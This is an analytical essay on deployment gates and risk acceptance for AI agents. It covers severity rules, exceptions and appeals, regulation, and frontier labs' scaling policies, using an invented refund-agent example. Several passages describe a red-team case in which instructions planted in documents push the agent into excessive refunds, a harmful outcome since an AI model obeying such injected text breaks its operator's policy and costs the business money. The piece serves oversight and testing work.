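In a made-up example, an agent fails in 4% of sessions, 80% of failures cause harm, and the average harm is 60 units, so the expected loss is 1.92 units per session. Adding a limit check outside the model leaves the failure rate at 4% but cuts the share of failures that cause harm to 1%. The remaining harms average 70 units, and the expected loss falls to 0.028 units per session. If an engineer accidentally switched off the check, the expected loss would return to 1.92 units, an almost seventyfold increase.

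If the retailer had lowered the finding to medium because the check existed, the finding would no longer block deployment, and nobody would have to show that the check worked. The retailer should leave the severity at high and record the *residual risk*, which is the risk that remains after counting safeguards shown to work. The check still counts at step 5 of the gate, where the retailer must show that it works.

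Anyone may ask for a change in severity, but the independent verifier decides. A requested increase should apply immediately, while a decrease should wait until the verifier approves it. The reason for a decrease has to concern one of the four questions. If the "payment details" turn out to be dummy records that testers added to the database, there was no harm and the rating should fall. A launch date or a promised repair doesn't change the harm, so neither justifies a lower rating. The record should keep the old rating and the reason for the change, so that a later reviewer can see whether ratings tend to fall just before launches.

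### R-BED's authorization rules

R-BED, published in November 2026, is the fullest recent specification of this kind of gate. Srivastava sets eight conditions for deploying a system or allowing a restricted use.

| Rule | Condition |
|---|---|
| 1. Current authorization | A named person has authorised the use, and the authorization has not expired |
| 2. Invalidation | The record lists what would void the authorization and how the organisation would notice |
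| 3. No refuted claim | Tests have not disproved an important claim about the system, and evidence supports every absolute prohibition |
| 4. Unresolved is not safe | No full deployment while a claim about a high-consequence harm lacks adequate evidence |
| 5. Real restrictions | A restricted use has limits on scope, exposure, time and population, and a proven control blocks any unresolved path to a high-consequence harm |
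| 6. Evidence for controls | A safeguard counts only if evidence shows that it works, and limits on the agent's authority don't depend on the model |
| 7. Independence | For high-consequence uses, the builders' own evidence is not enough, and the approver owns neither the evaluation nor the business |
| 8. Residual risk | The record gives an upper bound or admits that nobody can estimate the risk, and never assumes zero |

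Rule 7 uses four levels of independence for evidence. I0 evidence comes from the team that builds or runs the system, I1 from a separate team under the same management, I2 from an independent function with its own reporting line, and I3 from an outside party with no commercial stake in the result. The strict view of closure would require I2 or I3 evidence for the refund finding, whereas rule 7 excludes only a case that relies entirely on I0 evidence.

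Rules 3 and 4 depend on whether each claim is supported, refuted, unresolved or not applicable. To support a claim about a failure rate, the tester first sets the highest tolerable rate, then compares it with the upper confidence bound of the result.

In Srivastava's teaching example, which uses invented results, testers plant instructions in documents that a refund agent reads. The agent tries to pay too much in three of 20 trials, which refutes the claim that such instructions can't override the refund policy. The testers then force 25 attempts at an excessive refund, and none goes through. But the upper bound on the rate at which such refunds could get through is 13.7%, above the team's 10% limit for a small pilot, so the claim that the server rejects excessive refunds remains unresolved.

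The team adds a separate authorization check on the server. An independent reviewer forces 60 more attempts, again without a payment, and the bound falls to 6.0%. The evidence now supports the claim for the pilot, which runs for 30 days on 5% of customer requests. Full deployment remains blocked because the team has an absolute rule against unauthorised refunds and no evidence from realistic operation that the agent complies. The server's checks justify the pilot. The 5% limit would not be enough by itself, because it only reduces the number of customers exposed to the same failure.

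A team also has to fix the method for calculating the bound in advance. The 13.7% and 6.0% figures come from two-sided 95% intervals, while the formula behind the usual 29, 299 and 2,995 clean trials is one-sided. After 30 clean trials, the one-sided bound is 9.5% and the two-sided bound is 11.6%, so a team with a 10% limit could pass or fail on the same data depending on which bound it chose.

R-BED, a preprint by a single author, Srivastava, is useful as a detailed design, but there is no evidence yet that it leads to better decisions. Srivastava lists seven untested hypotheses, including that reviewers would agree on the ratings and that the rules would stop unsupported deployments without stopping many sound ones. Srivastava also warns that a record can meet all eight rules and still describe an unsafe system if the tests were poor.

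### A gate from financial software

FINOS's *Deployment Gating*, a control from an open-source foundation for the financial industry, covers ordinary software and is closer to what companies already do. An organisation must define which conditions block a release, and it may set stricter ones for riskier applications. In the control's examples, a release needs a code scan with no new critical or high findings, no passwords or keys left in the code, and a security test of the running application within the past 14 days. The organisation must also keep the result of every gate check, including any override.

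FINOS also links the gate to repair deadlines. In its example, a high finding with a seven-day deadline might not block a release on day 1 but will on day 8. This gives engineers time to deal with the many findings that scanners produce. The rule doesn't suit the refund finding, because a customer can use the winning phrase on the first day. The retailer could apply it to medium findings instead, so that the fault with gift refunds blocks new releases if nobody has repaired it after 30 days. Otherwise, a team could leave medium findings open for years.

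### When the test is wrong

A rule that blocks deployment on serious failures depends on accurate tests, and even carefully checked tests can be wrong. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of a well-known set of 500 programming problems. Three experts had reviewed each problem before OpenAI released the set in 2024. In the audit, at least six engineers examined each of the 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. Of those 138 problems, at least 59.4% had serious flaws in their tests or descriptions.

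| Flaw | Share of the 138 problems |
|---|---|
| Tests too narrow: they demand one particular way of writing the solution | 35.5% |
| Tests too wide: they check for things the problem didn't mention | 18.8% |
| Other flaws | 5.1% |

One test expected a function called "get_annotation", a name that the problem description never mentioned. A correct solution that used a different name failed.

The 59.4% covers only problems that OpenAI chose because a strong model often failed them. If all the others were sound, about 16% of the full set of 500 would be flawed. But the higher figure may be more relevant to a deployment gate, which also acts only on failures. Suppose 1% of a retailer's tests are wrong and fail every agent. If an agent also fails 10% of the sound tests, about one in 11 of its failures is a false alarm. If it improves until it fails only 0.5% of the sound tests, about two in three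 of its failures are false alarms. So if the tests stay the same as agents improve, a larger share of the failures that block deployment will be false alarms.

Faulty tests can also let bad systems through. OpenAI found that all the leading models it examined had been trained on some of the test problems or their solutions. One of them, GPT-5.2, solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible to solve from their descriptions. Relaxing the rule that blocks deployment would not fix this, and would make it easier to release a system whose passing results were weak evidence of its ability.

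The better remedy is to check each blocking failure quickly. If the retailer's verifier finds that a test failed the agent for paying exactly $200, the finding is invalid and the block ends that day. The verifier should then correct the test and rerun it, because the agent might still fail the corrected version.

### When the label is wrong

Wrong severity labels from automated tools can also block deployments unnecessarily. *Boundary-Mutation Testing for Pattern-Based Secret Detection* (2026) examined scanners that look for passwords and keys in code. On 292,527 lines from four open-source projects, the scanner with the lowest alarm rate of the three compared raised ten alarms, all of them false. Six were labeled "critical", although the supposed password was a placeholder in a documentation example. A deployment gate that relied on these labels would have blocked releases because of that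 placeholder. Four projects are too few to estimate how often this happens elsewhere.

A rule can build in the same mistake. *AGO AI Quality Gate* lists failures that always block deployment, whatever settings a team chooses. The list sensibly includes leaks of personal data, but also formatting errors in answers. Under such a rule, the refund agent's wrongly formatted dates would block deployment just as the leaked payment details would.

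The retailer can let tools propose a severity, but a person should answer the four questions soon after a finding blocks a release. A finding proposed as "critical" should block the release until then, because checking whether a password is a placeholder takes minutes.

### Gates that people learn to bypass

If a gate blocks too often, people may find ways around it. Studies of security scanners partly support this worry. *A Comparative Study of Software Secrets Reporting by Secret Detection Tools* (2023) cites a warning by Chess and McGraw that a tool with many false alarms may catch nothing because people stop using it. Developers can also override such tools' warnings because false alarms are common. But Rahman, Imtiaz and colleagues argue in an industrial case study, *Why secret detection tools are not enough* (2022), that false alarms are not the whole problem. Improving the tests may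 therefore not be enough to stop people from bypassing a gate.

AI gates can raise enough false alarms to cause trouble. *Verify-Gated Completion as Admission Control in a Governed Multi-Agent Runtime* (2026) reports a trial in which a checker ran in the background but couldn't block anything. It would have blocked 518 cases, only two of them (0.39%) correctly. Salas's completeness rule had a similar fault, as it blocked every new packet. Neither result shows how people would have responded to real blocks, and the studies of security scanners don't cover AI deployment gates. The risk that people would bypass these gates is plausible, but nobody has measured it.

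The retailer can reduce the risk by first running its gate in the background, as in that trial, and having an independent person judge each proposed block. It should switch the gate on only when most of the blocks are sound. FINOS recommends telling engineers which check failed, which findings caused it, and what they need to do, because poor feedback encourages workarounds. The list of blocking conditions should also be short. The gate should control the only route to production, because engineers may otherwise bypass it when the agent has serious failures.

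### Appeals while the block stays in force

People who think a block is wrong should be able to appeal it instead of working around it. The appeal should go to someone outside the project who has no stake in the launch and can get technical advice. It can challenge the test, the evidence or the severity rating. It can't rest on the consequences of delay, since even serious consequences don't show that the finding is mistaken. A team that accepts the finding but wants to launch anyway needs to request an exception instead of appealing, and a different person may need to decide that request.

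The block has to stay in force during the appeal, as it does under Bodkin and colleagues' "Appeal Pending" state and Srivastava's *escalate* output. If a team could launch while appealing, customers' payment details might be public by the time its appeal was rejected. The retailer should also give the reviewer a deadline, such as two working days, so that a mistaken block delays the launch only briefly. If the reviewer misses the deadline, the appeal should go to someone more senior while the block continues.

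The team can't change a threshold during an appeal either. If a 1% limit proves unreasonable, the retailer can change it for later versions, after a review that doesn't depend on this launch. Setting a threshold early doesn't make it correct. In *Operational AI Deployment Assurance*, Alsayed (2026) uses facial recognition systems to argue that a system can look acceptable on one measure but become unstable when a threshold shifts. The retailer can check for this before the real test by calculating which results would pass at 0.5%, 1% and 2%. If small changes would often reverse the decision, the retailer needs to run more trials.

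How often appeals succeed also shows whether the gate works well. The tests are probably sound if reviewers overturn one block in 50, but if they overturn half, the retailer should fix the tests before people stop taking the gate seriously.

A block is hardest to defend when the blocked version contains an urgent fix. Suppose the version in service reveals payment details, and a new version fixes this but still overpays. Under the algorithm, the critical finding stops the old version too, so the block doesn't have the seemingly perverse effect of keeping the leak in service. Human staff handle refunds until a safe version is ready. A retailer can manage that for a week, but a hospital or an emergency line may have nobody to take over, and shutting down its system could do more harm than the open finding. FINOS requires a process for such emergencies and recommends that a security lead or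 on-call manager approve each override as it happens. The override must be time-limited, and a follow-up task should ensure that someone returns to the bypassed condition.

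## The view that a named authority may accept a serious failure

An emergency override lets a manager release a version despite an open serious finding when waiting would do more harm. Some people would allow this outside emergencies too. They want the policy to name a senior person who may accept a serious finding for a limited time and must sign for it.

The case for this view starts from the fact that every release carries some risk. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that good choices can make AI's risks very small but never "precisely zero". Testing can't show a risk of zero either. After 2,995 clean trials, the failure rate could still be just under 0.1%, or nearly 1,000 failures in a million similar conversations. A retailer that launches its refund agent with every finding closed still accepts that risk, usually without anyone writing it down.

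Delay can also hurt people. If the retailer's staff are nine days behind on refunds, blocking the agent leaves customers waiting for money they are owed. But delay can give a team time to fix problems. Anthropic postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the delay helped the company find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Someone asking for an exception should therefore compare the harm of waiting with what the team could repair in that time.

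Supporters also argue that allowing a signed decision is more honest than forbidding one. If the policy offers no way to proceed, a team that badly wants to launch will probably try to get the finding lowered from high to medium. The record would then understate the harm, and nobody would answer for the launch. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* makes a similar argument about company safety policies, preferring honesty about constraints to commitments that companies won't keep. The argument is weaker where an independent verifier controls severity, because the team can't lower it quietly, but a signature still makes someone answerable for the decision.

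### An exception for the refund finding

Suppose the retailer has closed the finding about payment details and removed the agent's access to store credit, and only the overpayment finding still blocks launch. The retailer wants to launch on December 1, but the refund tool's supplier will not deliver an update that can reject any refund above $200 until December 9. The retailer's exception might look like this.

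| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Failure | Certain wordings persuade the agent to refund more than $200 |
| Evidence | Three overpayments in 200 adversarial trials, with transcripts and refund-tool calls |
| Status and severity | Open, high |
| Reason | Refunds are nine days late, and the tool can't enforce the limit before December 9 |
| Compensating control | The payment processor stops the agent's account at $5,000 a day, and staff handle any further refunds |
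| Proof that it works | A tester reached the cap and then forced 299 more payments, 50 of them at the same moment; the processor rejected all 299 |
| Scope | This build only, for signed-in customers, with no store credit |
| Residual risk | Up to $70,000 over 14 days, or about $6,000 if the daily check works |
| Approver | The chief operating officer, by name, with the agreement of the head of customer service |
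| Expiry | The end of December 14 |
| Conditions for withdrawal | Overpayments above $1,000 in total, a failed test of the cap, a missed remediation date, or any change to the model, instructions or tools outside the planned repair |
| Remediation date | December 11, which leaves three days for the retest |

The retailer needs an exception because the cap limits the loss from overpayments but doesn't prevent them. If a control prevented every overpayment, the gate could allow a restricted use without anyone accepting the failure.

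The $5,000 daily cap limits the residual risk to $70,000 over fourteen days, which would be the loss if every refund were improper and nobody noticed. Each morning, a script lists the orders with refunds totaling more than $200, and staff check them. Overpayments could reach $1,000 without triggering withdrawal, and the agent could then lose another $5,000 before the next check, or $6,000 in total. These figures let the chief operating officer compare a known maximum loss with the benefit of faster refunds, which would not be possible if the entry merely called the risk "low".

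The test of the cap includes simultaneous payments because a system may check the day's total before it has recorded the previous payment. The agent also must not have a login that can change the cap, because the control would then depend on the behaviour of the agent it is supposed to limit.

The exception changes the gate's result but leaves the finding open and its severity high. The owner must still repair the agent, and the independent verifier must run the closing test. If the finding is still open when the exception expires, it becomes a blocker again, and the gate returns *stop* because the agent is already in service. The repaired build needs its own run through the gate because this exception doesn't cover it.

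Renewing an exception should require a new record and a more senior approver. A second exception usually means the repair is late, and the people who approved the first one may not want to admit their estimate was wrong.

### When an exception changes the severity

The *Release Exceptions Policy* (2026) of a small open-source project instead allows an exception to reduce a high-severity failure to medium "for temporary operation". The only required fields in a request are the failed check, the approver, the reason and the expiry date. In the project's example, the "repo-owner" asks for more time because there is too little historical data for a trend check.

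The policy has sensible safeguards. The gate ignores expired exceptions and lists the ones it has applied, and the project must mention them in its release notes. Nobody may use an exception to skip a critical safety control permanently. These safeguards are probably enough for a missing trend chart in a small project.

The agent could launch on December 1 whether the exception left the refund finding at high or lowered it to medium, but lowering it would cause problems because other rules also depend on severity. The repair deadline would move from seven days to 30, and a less senior manager might be able to approve the next exception. A report to the board would also show one fewer high finding, although customers could still get the agent to overpay.

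The policy also doesn't require a compensating control or prevent the person responsible for a repair from approving its delay. A retailer has someone else who could approve the delay, though a project with one maintainer may not.

### Who may sign

The more harm a failure could cause, the more senior the person who accepts it should be. The retailer could reasonably use the following rule.

| Severity | Who may accept it | Longest exception |
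|---|---|---|
| Low | The product manager | 90 days |
| Medium | The head of the department | 30 days |
| High | An executive outside the department that wants the launch | 14 days |
| Critical | The chief executive and a board committee together, if the policy allows acceptance at all | 72 hours |

Low and medium findings don't block deployment, so accepting one only excuses a missed repair deadline.

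CDDO's model for public services similarly raises the level of accountability as risk increases. The product owner is accountable for a low-risk service and a named senior owner for a medium-risk one. A high-risk service involves an assurance board, and a critical one must also come to a minister's attention. Departments may tighten the model's accuracy thresholds but need the AI Governance Board's approval to relax them.

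The evaluated agent, the remediation owner and the evaluator should never sign the acceptance of a serious failure, however senior they are. The agent would be removing the obstacle to its own release, and the remediation owner would be excusing their own unfinished repair. The evaluator would gain a stake in the decision and might then hesitate to report a later test that made the decision look bad.

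All three can still give information. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes Claude's review of the risk assessment, which covers Claude's own model family. This is compatible with the rule as long as people make the decision and don't treat the model's agreement as independent evidence.

A harder question is whether the person who benefits from a launch may sign. Only someone responsible for the business can properly weigh delayed refunds against possible losses, but that person also has the most to gain from proceeding. R-BED excludes the owner of the business from approving high-consequence uses. The retailer's rule is a compromise because the chief operating officer doesn't run the refund department but still wants the company to do well. This is one reason to require a second person's agreement.

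### Permission in advance and permission for one launch

A policy permits acceptance in advance if it was in force before the finding opened and specifies which severities can be accepted, who decides and what evidence that person needs. Under such a policy, the chief operating officer applies an existing rule to the refund finding. If the retailer wrote the rule on November 30, after seeing the three overpayments, it would be making an exception for one launch. Even if the wording were identical, only the earlier rule would reflect limits the retailer chose without knowing which launch they would affect.

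As with a disputed threshold, any relaxation of a requirement should apply only to later findings. Few policies contain such a rule. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires the board to approve changes and the company to publish each new version on or before its effective date. Anthropic could therefore relax a requirement the same day it released a model that didn't meet the old one.

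Anthropic has changed requirements close to a launch before. On May 14, 2025, it excluded sophisticated insiders from the people its ASL-3 security standard had to protect against (Anthropic, 2026, list of versions). Eight days later, it released Claude Opus 4, its first model under that standard. Anthropic said the threats in question didn't depend on the few employees who might be able to steal a model. That reason may well be sound, but an outsider can't easily tell whether the company would have reached the same conclusion without a launch approaching.

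### Military, government and EU rules

The US military's MIL-STD-882E ranks a hazard by its severity and probability. Under the Pentagon's acquisition rules, a program manager may accept a medium or low risk. A program executive officer, who oversees several programs, may accept a serious risk, and the top acquisition official of the service concerned may accept a high risk. The official must sign the acceptance before the system exposes people to the hazard.

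The military ranks risks partly by probability, so a safeguard that makes an accident less likely can move the decision to a more junior official. This saves senior officials' time but gives the people running a program a reason to overstate how well its safeguard works. Under the retailer's rule, the approver depends on severity alone, so the cap on refunds doesn't change who has to sign.

NIST's Risk Management Framework, for US government information systems, gives the decision to authorize a system to an authorizing official. The official may delegate much of the preparation but not the decision or the signature. The official can deny authorization if the risk is unacceptable, or accept the risk with conditions and an end date. A chief operating officer who let an assistant approve exceptions in the issue tracker would break the rule against delegating the decision, even if the tracker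 recorded the officer's name.

The White House budget office's memorandum M-25-21, of April 2025, sets minimum practices for US federal agencies' use of "high-impact" AI, including testing before deployment. An agency's chief AI officer may waive these practices for a particular system, but must put the decision in writing, base it on a risk assessment of that system, and report it to the budget office. The officer may grant a waiver only if following the requirement would increase overall risks to safety or rights, or would create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations.

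The first ground is a legal version of the argument that delay can cause harm. It is demanding because the officer has to compare the risk of proceeding with the risk of complying. The second ground allows more discretion, since an agency can describe many operations as critical. A waiver under the memorandum also differs from the refund exception, because the retailer has tested its agent and knows how it fails, while an agency that waives testing may not know which failures it is accepting.

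Article 9 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires providers of high-risk systems to reduce risks as far as technically feasible through design and to add controls for those they can't eliminate. The provider must judge the remaining risk acceptable, both for each hazard and overall. It must also test the system against metrics and thresholds it has set beforehand. But the article sets no general figure for acceptable risk, and the provider makes the first judgement about its own product.

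In exceptional cases, Article 46 lets a national market surveillance authority, the regulator that polices products on sale, allow a specific high-risk system into use before its conformity assessment is complete. The reason must be public security or the protection of life and health, the environment, or key industrial and infrastructure assets. The permission lasts only while the assessment continues, and the assessment must be completed without undue delay.

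Article 46 lets a regulator permit a system before its paperwork is finished, but only if the regulator concludes that the system meets the Act's substantive requirements. It does not let the regulator accept a known failure, though people could read it that way. In an urgent case, police or civil protection authorities may start using a system and request permission during or after its use. If the regulator refuses, they must stop using it immediately and discard the results.

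The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closest to a commitment made in advance. Companies that sign its safety chapter define measurable tiers of risk and explain how they will decide whether a risk is acceptable, with a margin for error. If they find a risk unacceptable, they must not proceed until they have reduced it. They may withhold, restrict or withdraw a model, but the code doesn't give an executive a separate power to approve a launch after an unfavourable result. The code's weakness is that the companies propose their own criteria.

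### How AI developers decide

The largest AI developers have policies for catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon. These policies are for assessing a model's overall danger, not for managing individual findings, but they specify who accepts the remaining risk.

| Developer and version | Who decides | Who advises | Provision about competitors |
|---|---|---|---|
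| Anthropic, July 2026 | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Internal experts and, in some cases, outside reviewers | It may argue that its models add little to the risk from other companies' models, but the board and a trust must then approve |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | The chief executive or a delegate, whom the board can overrule | An internal Safety Advisory Group | It may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |
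| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Internal governance councils | The teams that prepare the safety case | Its adoption of the policy's measures may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones |

Google DeepMind revised its *Frontier Safety Framework* in September 2025 and extended its safety reviews to some large internal deployments. The table uses the February version for the councils' role and the provision on competitors.

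#### Anthropic

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to deploy a model only if the model's capabilities were far enough below the policy's thresholds or the required safeguards were in place.

Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, replaced the gate with something closer to risk acceptance. Anthropic now separates the measures it plans to take regardless of what other companies do from those it thinks the whole industry should take, and it doesn't commit to taking the industry-wide measures alone. In regular public Risk Reports, it estimates the remaining risk and explains whether its models' benefits justify that risk. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of implementing the policy, make the final decision.

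Anthropic's reason is that one company's pause may not make the world safer. If careful developers stopped and others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic can therefore argue for proceeding by comparing its own risk with that of its rivals. When this comparison plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the board, must also approve the Risk Report.

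The policy also commits Anthropic to delay in two situations. If Anthropic has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all the competitors at that level have strong safety measures, it will delay until it matches them. Neither commitment applies if a careless competitor is close behind, which is when commercial pressure would be greatest. The policy then leaves the decision to judgement, although Anthropic says it would strongly consider a pause.

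Critics regard version 3.0 as a retreat. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi reports that the policy advocate Nathan Calvin accused Anthropic of abandoning its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when it couldn't show that risks were under control. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a forum post written in a personal capacity, replies that the company could always revise its policy and had warned that it might do so if competitors didn't make similar commitments. This answers the charge of a broken promise, but not the practical criticism that Anthropic can now deploy without the safeguards through its ordinary procedure, when the old policy required it to make a public change first.

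Anthropic has published four revisions since. Version 3.1 clarified that the company may pause even where the policy doesn't require it. Version 3.2 let the trust demand an outside review and approve the reviewers. Version 3.3 revised the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. Version 3.4, in force from July 8, 2026, changed the threshold for automated research. It also guaranteed access to completely unredacted reports to at least 200 employees, rather than to all regular-clearance staff.

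The research threshold has already caused difficulty. Anthropic treats it as crossed if, among other conditions, the company sees AI double the pace of progress or expects it to. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that on November 10 Anthropic told investors it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models. A day earlier, it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. Both statements can be true, but the policy requires an outside review only if the trust requests one or a significantly redacted report covers a model that crosses the threshold, so it isn't clear whether a conclusion about the company's overall progress would require one.

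#### OpenAI

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the Safety Advisory Group assesses whether safeguards are sufficient and makes a recommendation. The chief executive or a designee then decides and accepts any residual risk. A board committee oversees the process, and the board can reverse the decision.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets four conditions in its provision on competitors. The company promises to confirm that the risk landscape has really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, assess that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective" than the competitor's. The public acknowledgement is valuable because it lets outsiders see that the company has relaxed its requirements. The last condition is less reassuring, since a company can do better than a careless rival and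 still have inadequate safeguards.

It can also be hard to tell what OpenAI's leaders are accepting. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique on a discussion forum, objects that the framework generally doesn't specify how confident the company must be that a safeguard works. Without such a requirement, two executives could sign off under the same rule with very different amounts of evidence. The refund exception meets this objection by recording 299 attempts to get past the cap.

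In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). It doesn't appear to have published the new version. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, from September 1, used the existing framework to class GPT-6 Astra as the company's first model with critical cybersecurity capabilities. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), from November 18, describes new processes, including safety cases and a safety review before a model moves to the next stage, but doesn't announce a revised framework. It reports that the company held back GPT-6.1 Astra for more safety work, but it says only that the Safety Advisory Group "may" review the company's determinations.

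There is also some doubt about whether OpenAI still has its preparedness team, which does the assessments. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team in July. OpenAI says the team still exists, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026). An executive can't make an informed decision to accept a risk without people who can assess it and are willing to advise against a launch.

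### The signer seldom bears the harm

The main objection to risk acceptance is that the person who signs rarely suffers the consequences. This isn't a serious problem for the refund finding, because the retailer wants the launch and would lose the money itself, so the chief operating officer is mostly taking a risk on the company's behalf. If the agent revealed payment details instead, the retailer would gain from an earlier launch while its customers faced fraud, a risk they had not agreed to and probably wouldn't know about.

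Supporters of risk acceptance can reply that disclosure lets outsiders judge the decision. Anthropic's public Risk Reports reveal much more than a private signature would, and staff who see fuller versions can object if the public one is misleading. But GovAI points out that the reports still rely largely on what the company says about itself. Disclosure also helps people only if they can act on it, and while a retailer's customer can refuse to use the chat, nobody can opt out of the effects of a biological weapon.

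Liability can make a company pay for some of the harm it causes. Amodei wants firms to remain liable for damage caused by their negligence even if they have complied with AI regulations, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Otherwise, a company that granted an exception could use a properly completed form as a defence. Liability works reasonably well when the company can afford the loss. But if a launch could cause $10 billion of damage and the company is worth $1 billion, it can lose at most a tenth of what others might lose. The company also pays rather than the executive who signed the exception, and that executive may have left by then.

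Outside review addresses the signer's bias more directly. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its models as of July 15 were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR had the right to disclose whether it had done so. The review is evidence that a reviewer with extensive access can publicly disagree with the company it reviews.

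METR published its review on November 5, nearly four months after the date it concerned. Under Anthropic's policy, outside reviewers receive a report within a week of the board receiving it and have 30 days to comment. The chief executive has usually approved the report by then. The company hopes to complete outside reviews before the board's own review and may eventually require this. Until it does, an outside review can more easily influence the next decision than the one it examines.

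A reviewer would have more influence if somebody could act on its assessment. thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* quotes Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, on a proposal that would let the US Commerce Department use an independent evaluator's assessment to support a request that a court block a model with dangerous capabilities and insufficient safeguards. Calvin objects that the company's draft bill would make it extremely hard for the government to block a model. The dispute is partly about who has the burden of proof. A company's internal gate can hold a model until someone shows that it is safe enough, but under this proposal the government would have to persuade a court that it isn't.

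Without waiting for new laws, a company could also adopt the military's rule that when an official accepts a serious or high risk, a user representative of similar rank must agree. For the refund agent, the head of customer service can fill this role, although an employee can't speak as freely for customers as customers could for themselves. If an exception exposed customers' data, the retailer would need someone from outside the company who could refuse it. That person could reasonably represent the retailer's customers for two weeks, but it is hard to see who could consent to a catastrophic risk on behalf of everyone it might affect.

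## The view that some risks may never be accepted

If nobody can consent to a risk on behalf of the people it threatens, a policy can forbid anyone from accepting it. A *non-waivable risk* is one for which the policy allows no exceptions, whoever asks. The refund agent's overpayments would be a poor candidate, because the retailer can recover from a $6,000 loss. A leak of customers' payment details is a better one, because an executive's signature would show only that the retailer accepted the risk, not that its customers did.

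Ordinary exceptions are tolerable partly because someone can end them. If overpayments pass $1,000, the retailer can switch the agent off and has lost little. But if the agent leaks card numbers, switching it off doesn't help customers whose numbers are already for sale, so an expiry date on the exception hardly protects them.

Allowing waivers also encourages people to request them, and most requests will come when a launch is days away or a rival has just released something better. A chief executive who can't grant exceptions can point to the policy instead of having to defend every refusal to colleagues and investors. Engineers also have more reason to design a failure out early if they know nobody can excuse it later. Both effects are plausible but untested.

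A risk could be made non-waivable on any of four grounds: the law forbids the use, the harm could be catastrophic or irreversible, the people exposed have not agreed to a harm that money can't repair, or nobody knows what the risk is because the evaluation was altered or never run.

### Uses that the law forbids

Executives cannot authorise what the law forbids the company to do. Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans certain practices. *Prohibited practices*, a summary by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, describes them as manipulation, exploitation, social control and surveillance. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* added two bans that apply from December 2, 2026. One covers AI systems that generate or alter realistic intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent, and the other covers systems that generate or alter child sexual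 abuse material.

Suppose the retailer adds a tool that edits customers' photographs to show them wearing its clothes, and testers find a prompt that makes it undress the person in the picture. If the ban applies, nobody at the retailer can sign an exception. Working out whether it applies takes some care, because the amended text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), has different tests for companies that supply a system and companies that use one.

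A supplier breaks the ban if it intends the system to make such images. It also breaks the ban if the system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards and people can foreseeably and repeatably get such images from it without significant technical changes. A user breaks the ban only by using the system to make such images. A retailer that puts the system into service under its own name would probably count as a supplier.

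Under the European Union's explanatory recitals, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such images or sufficiently reduce their likelihood. So even this ban tolerates some failures. An executive can't waive the ban, but somebody must still judge whether the safeguards are adequate, and the people who want to launch should not make that judgment.

Article 5 of the EU AI Act contains exceptions. *Prohibited AI Practices under the EU AI Act* (2025) distinguishes absolute prohibitions from relative ones. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* describes the rule on police use of live biometric identification as a general ban with three narrow exceptions.

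| Practice | Exceptions |
|---|---|
| Police use of live biometric identification in public places | Searching for missing people and certain crime victims; preventing an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack; identifying suspects in listed serious crimes |
| Inferring emotions at work or in education | Medical or safety reasons |
| Sorting people by biometric data to infer race, religion, political opinions and similar traits | Labelling or filtering lawfully acquired biometric data |
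| Generating intimate images of identifiable people | The person's explicit consent; medical diagnosis or treatment when the person cannot consent |
| Generating child sexual abuse material | Activities that national law permits, such as criminal investigations and testing whether a system complies with the ban |

None of these exceptions lets a company executive permit a use the article otherwise forbids. Legislators wrote them into the rule in advance. The police exception comes closest to a waiver, because an authority outside the police has to approve each use. In urgent cases, the police may start first and request approval within 24 hours, according to *Prohibited AI Practices*.

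Evaluators can test the clothing tool with photographs of adults who have consented. For child sexual abuse material, the exception for testing depends on national law, so evaluators need legal advice before attempting any test.

### Harm that is catastrophic or irreversible

Suppose each launch with an open finding carries a 1% chance of catastrophe, and executives approve 50 such launches. Each approval may look reasonable by itself, but the chance of at least one catastrophe is

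1 − 0.99^50 ≈ 40%.

If the harm were recoverable, people would learn from the first bad outcome to stop approving such launches, but after an irreversible catastrophe it is too late. The 50 approvals may also come from different companies, each seeing only its own share of the risk.

The obvious example is a model that helps someone make a biological weapon. For the retailer, an example might be an agent that reveals every customer's payment details. The harm would be far smaller, but the retailer still couldn't undo the disclosure.

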